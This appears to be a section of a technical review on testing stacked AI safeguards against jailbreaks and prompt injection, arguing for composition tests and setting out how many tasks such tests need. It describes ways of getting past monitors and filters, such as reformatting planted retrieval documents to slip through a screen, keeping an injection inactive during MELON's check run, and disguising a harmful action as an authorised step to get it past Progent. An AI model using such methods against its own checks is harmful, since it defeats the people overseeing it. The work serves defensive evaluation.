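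They conclude that the overlap can't be attributed to similarities in how the safeguards work. Most of it seems to come from some requests getting through more easily than others. This is useful to someone choosing between safeguards, but the multiplied figure still overstates the protection, since covariance caused by easy requests weakens a stack as much as covariance caused by similar safeguards.

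Results on the shared prompts can also mislead. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the attack succeeded on almost the same prompts as with no safeguard.

The second attack succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the genetic search. It did worse than the genetic search against every other safeguard, and it tried a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720. At least one of the two attacks succeeded in 64 of 300 attempts (21%), so a tester who used only the genetic search would have missed most of the guard's failures.

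All these success rates depend on an automated judge. When one of the researchers relabelled a sample of the answers by hand, the success rates rose by up to 6 points, but still no pair stood out from the repeated runs.

### Attacking the assembled stack

Because the guard model largely determines the results, Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a stack of the other six safeguards. The first and third estimates below are calculated from their published rates.

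| Six safeguards without the guard model, on Vicuna | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Product of the six separate success rates | 14% |
| Requests that succeeded in all six separate attacks | 47% |
| Product that counts the model's own resistance once | about 64% |
| Measured on the assembled stack | 57% (51–62) |
| Measured on the best single safeguard, the aggregator | 65% |

The first estimate is far too low, partly because it counts the model's own resistance six times. The attack fails on 26% of requests even with no safeguard, and each of the six rates includes those failures. We can correct this by dividing each rate by 74%, which gives the share of otherwise successful attacks that still succeed against that safeguard. Multiplying the six shares together, and then by 74%, gives about 64%. This figure is rough because any error in the 74% compounds, so the measured 57% is not evidence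 that the layers did better or worse than independent layers would.

Alotaibi and Ahmed compare the measured rate with the second estimate, 47%, and conclude that testing safeguards separately makes a stack look more effective than it is, because separate tests miss interactions between the safeguards. They found similar gaps of about 7 to 9 percentage points in four pairs of safeguards.

However, we would expect a gap of that size with no safeguards at all. Each run on the bare model succeeds on 74% of requests, and two runs have a correlation of 0.62. By the covariance formula, both runs succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 67% of requests. Counting only requests that succeed in both runs therefore lowers the success rate by 7 points through chance in the search. Requiring success in six runs would lower it further. The gaps may have little to do with interactions, although the advice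 to test the assembled stack is still sound.

The evidence of interaction is much stronger for harmless requests, which involve no random search. Of 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone, and 83 were refused by the stack of all seven. The 83 included 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, and the result was identical in all three runs. Without the guard model, the stack still refused 82% of harmless requests, while adapted attacks succeeded on 57% of harmful ones.

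Adding the guard model to the other six safeguards reduced attack success to 2.3%, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the other six added no measurable protection against this attack. They also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 26% to 83%.

Testing every stack would take a lot of work, since seven safeguards form 120 combinations of two or more, even ignoring order. To reduce this work, Luo and Han first choose good defences within each stage of the pipeline, then test combinations across stages. They consider usefulness and memory use as well as attack success, because stacking defences can make a model much less likely to answer.

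These results come from small chat models without tools. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* is closer to the agent setting because it studies rule-based and language-model gates on agents' actions. But it measured the correlations between these gates without an adaptive attacker, so the overlap could change when an attacker tries to get past both.

### Combined attacks that gained little

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *STACK* that an attack designed for layered defences succeeded on 71% of harmful requests, while the best standard attack succeeded on none. When they prepared the new attack without access to the target, it succeeded on 33%. A failed attack on layered defences is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how well the attacker adapted to all the layers.

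Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, tested attacks through several sources at once. His system runs an open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, and ranks inputs by whether they come from the operator, the user, retrieved documents or the web. The model first rewrites less trusted material as plain statements without commands. A separate program decides which actions to permit.

An attacking model tried to change the system's answers in 30 scenarios, with a budget of ten per scenario. Attacks through a single source succeeded in 4 scenarios, whether the attacker knew the defence or saw only the answers. Coordinated attacks through several sources succeeded in none.

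Chance could explain the difference between 4 and 0, and the true success rate of the coordinated attack could be as high as about 10%. If the difference is real, the search for coordinated attacks was probably weak. An attacker who controls several sources can use just one of them, so a good attacker should never do worse with several sources than with one. Shkolnikov also used a different search method for the coordinated attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

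The reason to expect no gain is stronger for actions, because the system gives anything derived from several inputs the trust level of the least trusted one. Two web pages together therefore have no more authority than one. Shkolnikov checked the rules over 8,729 configurations of inputs and found no way for untrusted material to authorise an action. The proof doesn't cover the wording of the answer, which the 30 scenarios tested.

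Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, found that a stack of prompt-injection detectors could catch an attack that defeated one of them. The defeated detector looks for changes in writing style and ignores texts of fewer than 100 tokens (words or parts of words). It caught all 20 long attacks but none of the 20 short versions.

The full stack caught all 20 short versions. Its trained classifier flagged every one, and without that classifier the stack caught 14. Munirathinam presents this as partial support for combining different kinds of detector. The result does show that the stack can still catch most of these attacks after losing one detector, but the other detectors caught nothing beyond what the classifier caught in this test. With only 20 cases, the full stack's true miss rate could be as high as about 14%.

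The attack targeted only the style detector. In a separate test, Munirathinam reworded 20 attacks to avoid a detector that compares texts with known phrasings, and the number it detected fell from 19 to 0. That detector still flagged 8 of the short attacks, because they had not been reworded to avoid it. A composition test would have applied both changes to the same texts and then adapted the result to the classifier.

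The stack without its classifier caught 22 of 30 injections (73%) written in the tone of ordinary business documents. That is about the same as the 70% it caught of the short attacks, even though these injections weren't written to target any particular detector. All these tests were scored on detection only, so they don't show how many of the altered texts would still have influenced a model.

The Llama-2 results in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* show how a weak search can produce a misleadingly low success rate. The search against the bare model succeeded on 15% of requests. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed tried, on the bare model, prompts found by searching against the aggregator, 42% succeeded. The first rate was low because the search had missed many attacks that worked on the model.

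### Which layer stopped the attack

A low success rate also doesn't show which layer stopped the attacks. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded the traffic between agents and their models during 900 attacks across three agent programs and five models, then sorted the attacks by where they ended.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused the malicious part of the task | 451 | 50.1% |
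| The model started it and then stopped | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent software blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The usual attack success rate covers only the last row. An AI judge classified each run twice, and people settled the 94 cases where the two verdicts differed or the judge couldn't decide.

The model complied fully in 325 runs, or 36%, and the attack then got past the agent software in 75% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall success rate of 27%. The product is exact whether or not the layers are independent, because the second rate covers only attacks that had already got past the model. These rates aren't enough to calculate the covariance between the layers, because the agent software was never tested on the attacks that the model refused. To measure it, testers would have to submit the actions those attacks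 requested directly to the software.

| Agent program | Model refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 69% | 12% |
| OpenClaw | 35% | 24% |
| Claude Code | 46% | 45% |

Models refused less often on OpenClaw than on Claude Code, yet attacks succeeded about half as often there. In one set of 20 runs on OpenClaw, kimi-k2.7-code never refused outright, but no attack succeeded. With the same model and type of attack, the success rate was 35% on Hermes and 100% on Claude Code. Someone who saw only the 0% success rate on OpenClaw might have credited the model and moved it to another agent program that lacked the protection that had stopped the attacks.

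Scoring by layer can still credit the wrong layer. The agent software Hermes labels messages from other agents with a warning that the sender is untrusted. For one model and one type of attack, Han replaced the warning with a more neutral description, and successful attacks rose from 0 to 12 out of 20. Han's scheme counts the original 20 runs as refusals by the model, even though the warning that helped stop the attacks came from Hermes.

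## The case for requiring a composition test in an adaptive evaluation

An adaptive attacker knows the defence, and published attack techniques are easy to combine. If a developer has tested a defence against only one technique at a time, the testing has left out combined attacks, which even an attacker with little money or skill would try. This is the basic argument for including a composition test in every adaptive evaluation.

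No paper, standard or institute appears to state this as a requirement. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, comes closest to the reasoning behind it. Its research suggested that models "often fail when faced with a combination of multiple techniques", according to the law firm Wiggin. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, lists seven kinds of attack that a benchmark should cover at a minimum, none of which is a combination. The requirement is therefore a proposal, and there are serious objections to it.

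### How little an adaptive attacker needs

*PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on making agents robust to prompt injection, separates two meanings of "adaptive", either of which can apply to an attacker without the other. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, while an iterative-adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing the results.

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much knowledge of the defence can help an attacker by itself. The paper tests a three-layer defence for a system that answers questions using retrieved documents, some of which an attacker has planted. The first layer screens each document, the second ranks them by a trust score, and the third takes a vote among three language models. Against planted documents from an earlier study, the defence cut attack success from 79% to 1%.

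Each of those documents began with the exact question the attacker was targeting, and the screen depended on spotting the repetition. Mohanty and colleagues then left the question out and gave each document an ordinary title. All 500 documents passed the screen. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. On a second set of questions, the rates were 85% and 86%.

They call this attacker "adaptive but minimal". It did no optimisation, queried no model and left the false text unchanged, so anyone who had read a description of the defence could have made the same change. The change lowered the attack's success on the undefended system from 79% to 56%, presumably because documents that repeat the question are easier to retrieve. A tester who chose techniques by their success on the undefended system might therefore have discarded the one that broke the defence.

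These experiments also come close to a composition test. The new format gets documents past the screen, while planting several documents overwhelms the other two layers, which check the retrieved documents as a group. With five documents in the original format, the attack succeeded 1% of the time. With the screen bypassed, it succeeded on 13% of questions when one of the five retrieved documents was false, and on 99% when all five were. The 62% in the main test is lower, probably because ordinary retrieval mixes in genuine documents. Nobody tested a single document in the original format, but the screen would probably have blocked it. If so, the two changes together raise the success rate by far more than the sum of their separate gains.

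*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested the twelve defences mentioned earlier against attackers that knew the defence, revised their attacks and had much larger budgets. The attacks came from gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a genetic search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the genetic search succeeded against it more than 95% of the time. The search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, which did best among the detectors.

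The search also found a combination, although it wasn't instructed to look for one. MELON, one of the twelve defences, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON. With full knowledge, it added a condition that kept the injection inactive during the second run, and success rose to 95%. The added condition got the injection past the check, while the rest of the injection persuaded the agent.

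### When one optimised attack is enough

Nasr and colleagues tested each of the twelve defences separately, using the method they thought most likely to beat it, and that was enough to beat most of them. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had similar success with misleading pop-ups on web pages, refining each one for up to ten rounds against the defence under test. Average success rates were about 92% on both kinds of web agent they studied.

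A developer whose defence fails this badly does not need a composition test, because the result could hardly be worse. In the earlier experiment with four agent frameworks, attacks through user messages alone succeeded so often that also altering tool results could add little. The requirement makes most sense when the separate attacks mostly fail, which is also the result developers are most likely to cite as evidence that a defence works.

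A good search can find useful combinations by itself, as it did with MELON, but only among the changes it is able to make. *PIPETTE* distinguishes searches limited to a fixed list of rewriting rules from open-ended ones, in which a language model can freely rewrite the injection over hundreds of queries per task. An open-ended search can reach any combination that fits inside the text it controls. But if it controls only one tool result, it can't discover that a false entry in the agent's memory would have helped.

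Searches also miss attacks they could have found. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. So a failed search is weak evidence that no combination works.

### The Progent test

Narisetty and colleagues wrote a protocol for testing "out-of-band" defences, which sit outside the model and decide which of its actions may proceed. The attacker knows the rules and can try four approaches:

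- optimising text against the deployed monitor
- forging the labels that record where data came from
- persuading the user to approve a harmful action
- looking for side channels, which are indirect ways for information to leak

The protocol measures attack success, how much of the agent's usefulness remains, how often the system asks the user for approval, and how much extra computation the defence needs. It does not call for combining any of the four approaches.

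In the first run of the protocol, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a single attack template. The defence held on average, but the results differed a lot between the three AgentDojo settings.

| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |

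The workspace tasks provide no evidence about Progent, because the small agent ignored the injections there even without a defence. In the other two settings, the adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a necessary, already authorised step so that the language model that writes Progent's rules would permit it. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that this gentler wording also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions.

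If that explanation is right, the disguise helped the attack past one barrier and hindered it at another. Running the disguised injection on the undefended agent would have tested this. In the Slack setting, the standard attack succeeds 10.8% of the time against Progent, about a fifth of its undefended rate of 58.3%. Suppose the disguised injection would have succeeded only 10% of the time without a defence. Its 4.2% success rate against Progent would then be about two fifths of its undefended rate. Progent would be a much weaker defence against the disguised injection than against the standard attack, even though the disguised injection succeeded less often. An attacker could try to exploit this by combining the disguise with something that restores the agent's compliance.

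Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, describe this as the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. That seems too strong, since Narisetty and colleagues cite adaptive tests by Progent's own developers, in which attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. Still, policy-based monitors as a class have had little adaptive testing.

Progent did far worse on TrustLift, the suite mentioned earlier, where every attack against it succeeded. According to *APEX*, another defence, DynamicGuardian, also stopped none of these attacks, and TaskShield only reduced their success rate to 78.55%. The agents and tasks differ from those in the AgentDojo test, so the rates are not directly comparable. But the TrustLift attacks combine skills that each look compatible with the task, so they may succeed without Progent authorising anything unusual. Narisetty and colleagues plan to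 study a similar attack next, one that uses only authorised actions.

### Choosing the pairs

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of techniques. The 67 techniques collected for the AI Security Leaderboard form 2,211 pairs, or 4,422 if order matters. Most would probably fail the composition test, given that only 5% to 14% of ordered pairs worked better than their parts in the test of twelve rewrites.

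Neither an attacker nor a tester has to try every combination. On Grok 4.5, combinations chosen by an experienced tester were universal jailbreaks far more often than random ones. Luo and Han reduce the number of attacks to test by grouping similar ones and testing representatives. If 67 techniques fell into eight groups, taking one from each would leave 28 pairs to test.

Testers can do better by pairing techniques that weaken different defensive layers. If an agent has an input filter, trained refusal and tool-call rules, taking the best technique against each layer gives three pairs to test. Such pairs can have the both-needed structure, in which the combination succeeds although each technique fails alone. Two techniques against the same layer are more likely to be substitutes for each other.

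Testers can find out which layer a technique weakens by running each technique separately and recording every layer's verdict. Mohanty and colleagues' records showed that the screen had blocked planted documents on 99 of 100 questions. It did so through a single indicator, which gave each document a score exactly at the threshold for blocking, so a tester who saw those records would know to target that indicator.

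This method will sometimes choose the wrong pairs. In the LlamaGuard-3 experiment, paraphrasing and the code encoding seemed to target different barriers, yet the combination succeeded on only a few more requests than paraphrasing alone. Missing a dangerous pair is worse than wasting some runs on a useless one, so it would be sensible to test a few random pairs as well.

### What a pass is worth

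Nasr and colleagues write that resisting automated attacks is necessary but not sufficient for a defence to be robust. Passing a composition test is also necessary but not sufficient. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) simulated 200 tasks in which an attacker could retry up to five times, and no attack succeeded. The paper calculates that the true success rate could still be as high as 2.5%, and that limit applies only to attacks like those simulated.

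A large test can also provide less evidence than its size suggests. *AgentShield* (2026), a paper on catching compromised agents with traps such as fake tools, reports 1,728 adaptive runs and no evasions on commercial models. But the runs repeat 48 attacks across four models, three languages and three trials. GPT-5-mini, one of the commercial models, refused every attack, so its runs didn't test the traps. On GPT-4o-mini, 43 attacks succeeded and the traps caught all of them, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%.

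So a composition test is best treated as a minimum requirement. If a cheap combination breaks the defence, the developer has found an important weakness. If it doesn't, the developer can move on to stronger attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) proposes a similar minimum, a low-cost audit to run before trusting a jailbreak defence. It includes at least one family of multi-turn attacks, because single-turn results did not predict multi-turn results for any of the six models tested. Composition tests are likewise worth including because results for separate techniques do not predict results for the combination.

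A fixed list of required pairs would soon lose its value because developers could train their defences against it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers regularly reassess their safeguards, for example when new jailbreaks appear. Each new technique also forms a new pair with every existing one. A requirement should therefore specify how to choose the pairs and let the tester select them.

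### The smallest sound design

| What to run | Why |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with neither technique | Shows how often the harm happens anyway |
| A alone | Measures A's separate gain |
| B alone | Measures B's separate gain |
| A with B, in both orders where order matters | Measures the combination |
| Nothing new: count the tasks that A or B broke separately | Gives the union |
| Harmless tasks, with and without the defence | Shows what the defence costs users |

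The baseline is the plain harmful request for a jailbreak, and the injection without either addition when testing two additions to a prompt injection. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) already compares plain prompts with altered versions on the same system, so adding a combination would be a modest extension.

Every condition should use the same tasks, scorer and total number of attempts, so ten attempts at the combination should be compared with the union of five attempts at each of the two techniques.

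In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li found up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks when they pooled three attacking models as with the best one alone. But three attackers presumably made about three times as many attempts, which may explain some or all of the gain. In the same experiment, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when only the first turn counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

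The union is still worth reporting because, as Maple and colleagues point out, a developer who fixes only the best-performing version of an attack may leave the system vulnerable on prompts where other versions succeed.

The harmless tasks are there to catch defences that, like ClawGuard, stop attacks by making the agent useless. Chu gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of legitimate behaviour, and notes that most published evaluations leave out the false-positive rate. In the Progent test, the defence cut the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

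### How many tasks the test needs

The interaction, pAB − pA − pB + p0, combines four measured rates, each with its own error. If each condition uses n different tasks, the variance of the interaction is the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four conditions. When all four rates are near 50%, each term is about 0.25/n and the variance is about 1/n, so a 95% interval extends about 1.96/√n on either side. Keeping that margin to 10 percentage points takes about 384 tasks per condition, or 1,536 runs with one attempt per task.

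A simple comparison of two attacks would need 384 runs in total for the same precision, so testing the interaction takes four times as many. Testers can reduce the number by using the same tasks in every condition. If the results of every pair of conditions have the same correlation r, the required number of tasks is multiplied by 1 − r.

| Assumptions | Tasks per condition for ±10 points |
|---|---|
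| Separate tasks, all rates near 50% | 384 |
| Same tasks, rates near 50%, correlation 0.5 | 192 |
| Same tasks, rates near 50%, correlation 0.62 | 146 |
| Separate tasks, rates of 1%, 8%, 8% and 64% | 149 |

The 0.62 is the average correlation between repeated runs of one attack in the study of seven safeguards. Results from different techniques may be less correlated, so testers should not assume the full saving. They can calculate the interaction separately for each task and base the interval on how much those values vary.

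The last row comes from the earlier example of two leaky barriers, where the combined attack succeeds 49 points more often than the sum predicts. Even 40 tasks per condition would give an interval of roughly ±19 points, narrow enough to detect an effect that large, so the failures that matter most to a developer also need the fewest tasks to detect.

Detecting small effects takes many more tasks. Narrowing the interval from ±10 to ±5 points takes four times as many, about 1,537 per condition. Most developers could not justify running that many just to learn whether two techniques are exactly additive, and a minimum test doesn't need to answer that question.

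Repeated runs help because a model's response to the same prompt can vary a lot. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten responses to each prompt, and for nearly one in five prompts the scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum. Mohanty and colleagues reran a ten-question pilot on the same inputs, and every result changed by 10 points. With 100 questions, the results varied by at most 2.3 points.

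But repeated runs can't replace a varied set of tasks. AgentDojo's 629 attack cases come from only 97 user tasks. If cases built on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, and the interval should account for that grouping.

A full search for a single attack can take far more runs than trying four fixed conditions once each. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives its adaptive attacker up to 200 complete runs of the agent for each case. On 384 cases, that would be up to 76,800 runs, 50 times the 1,536 needed for the four conditions.
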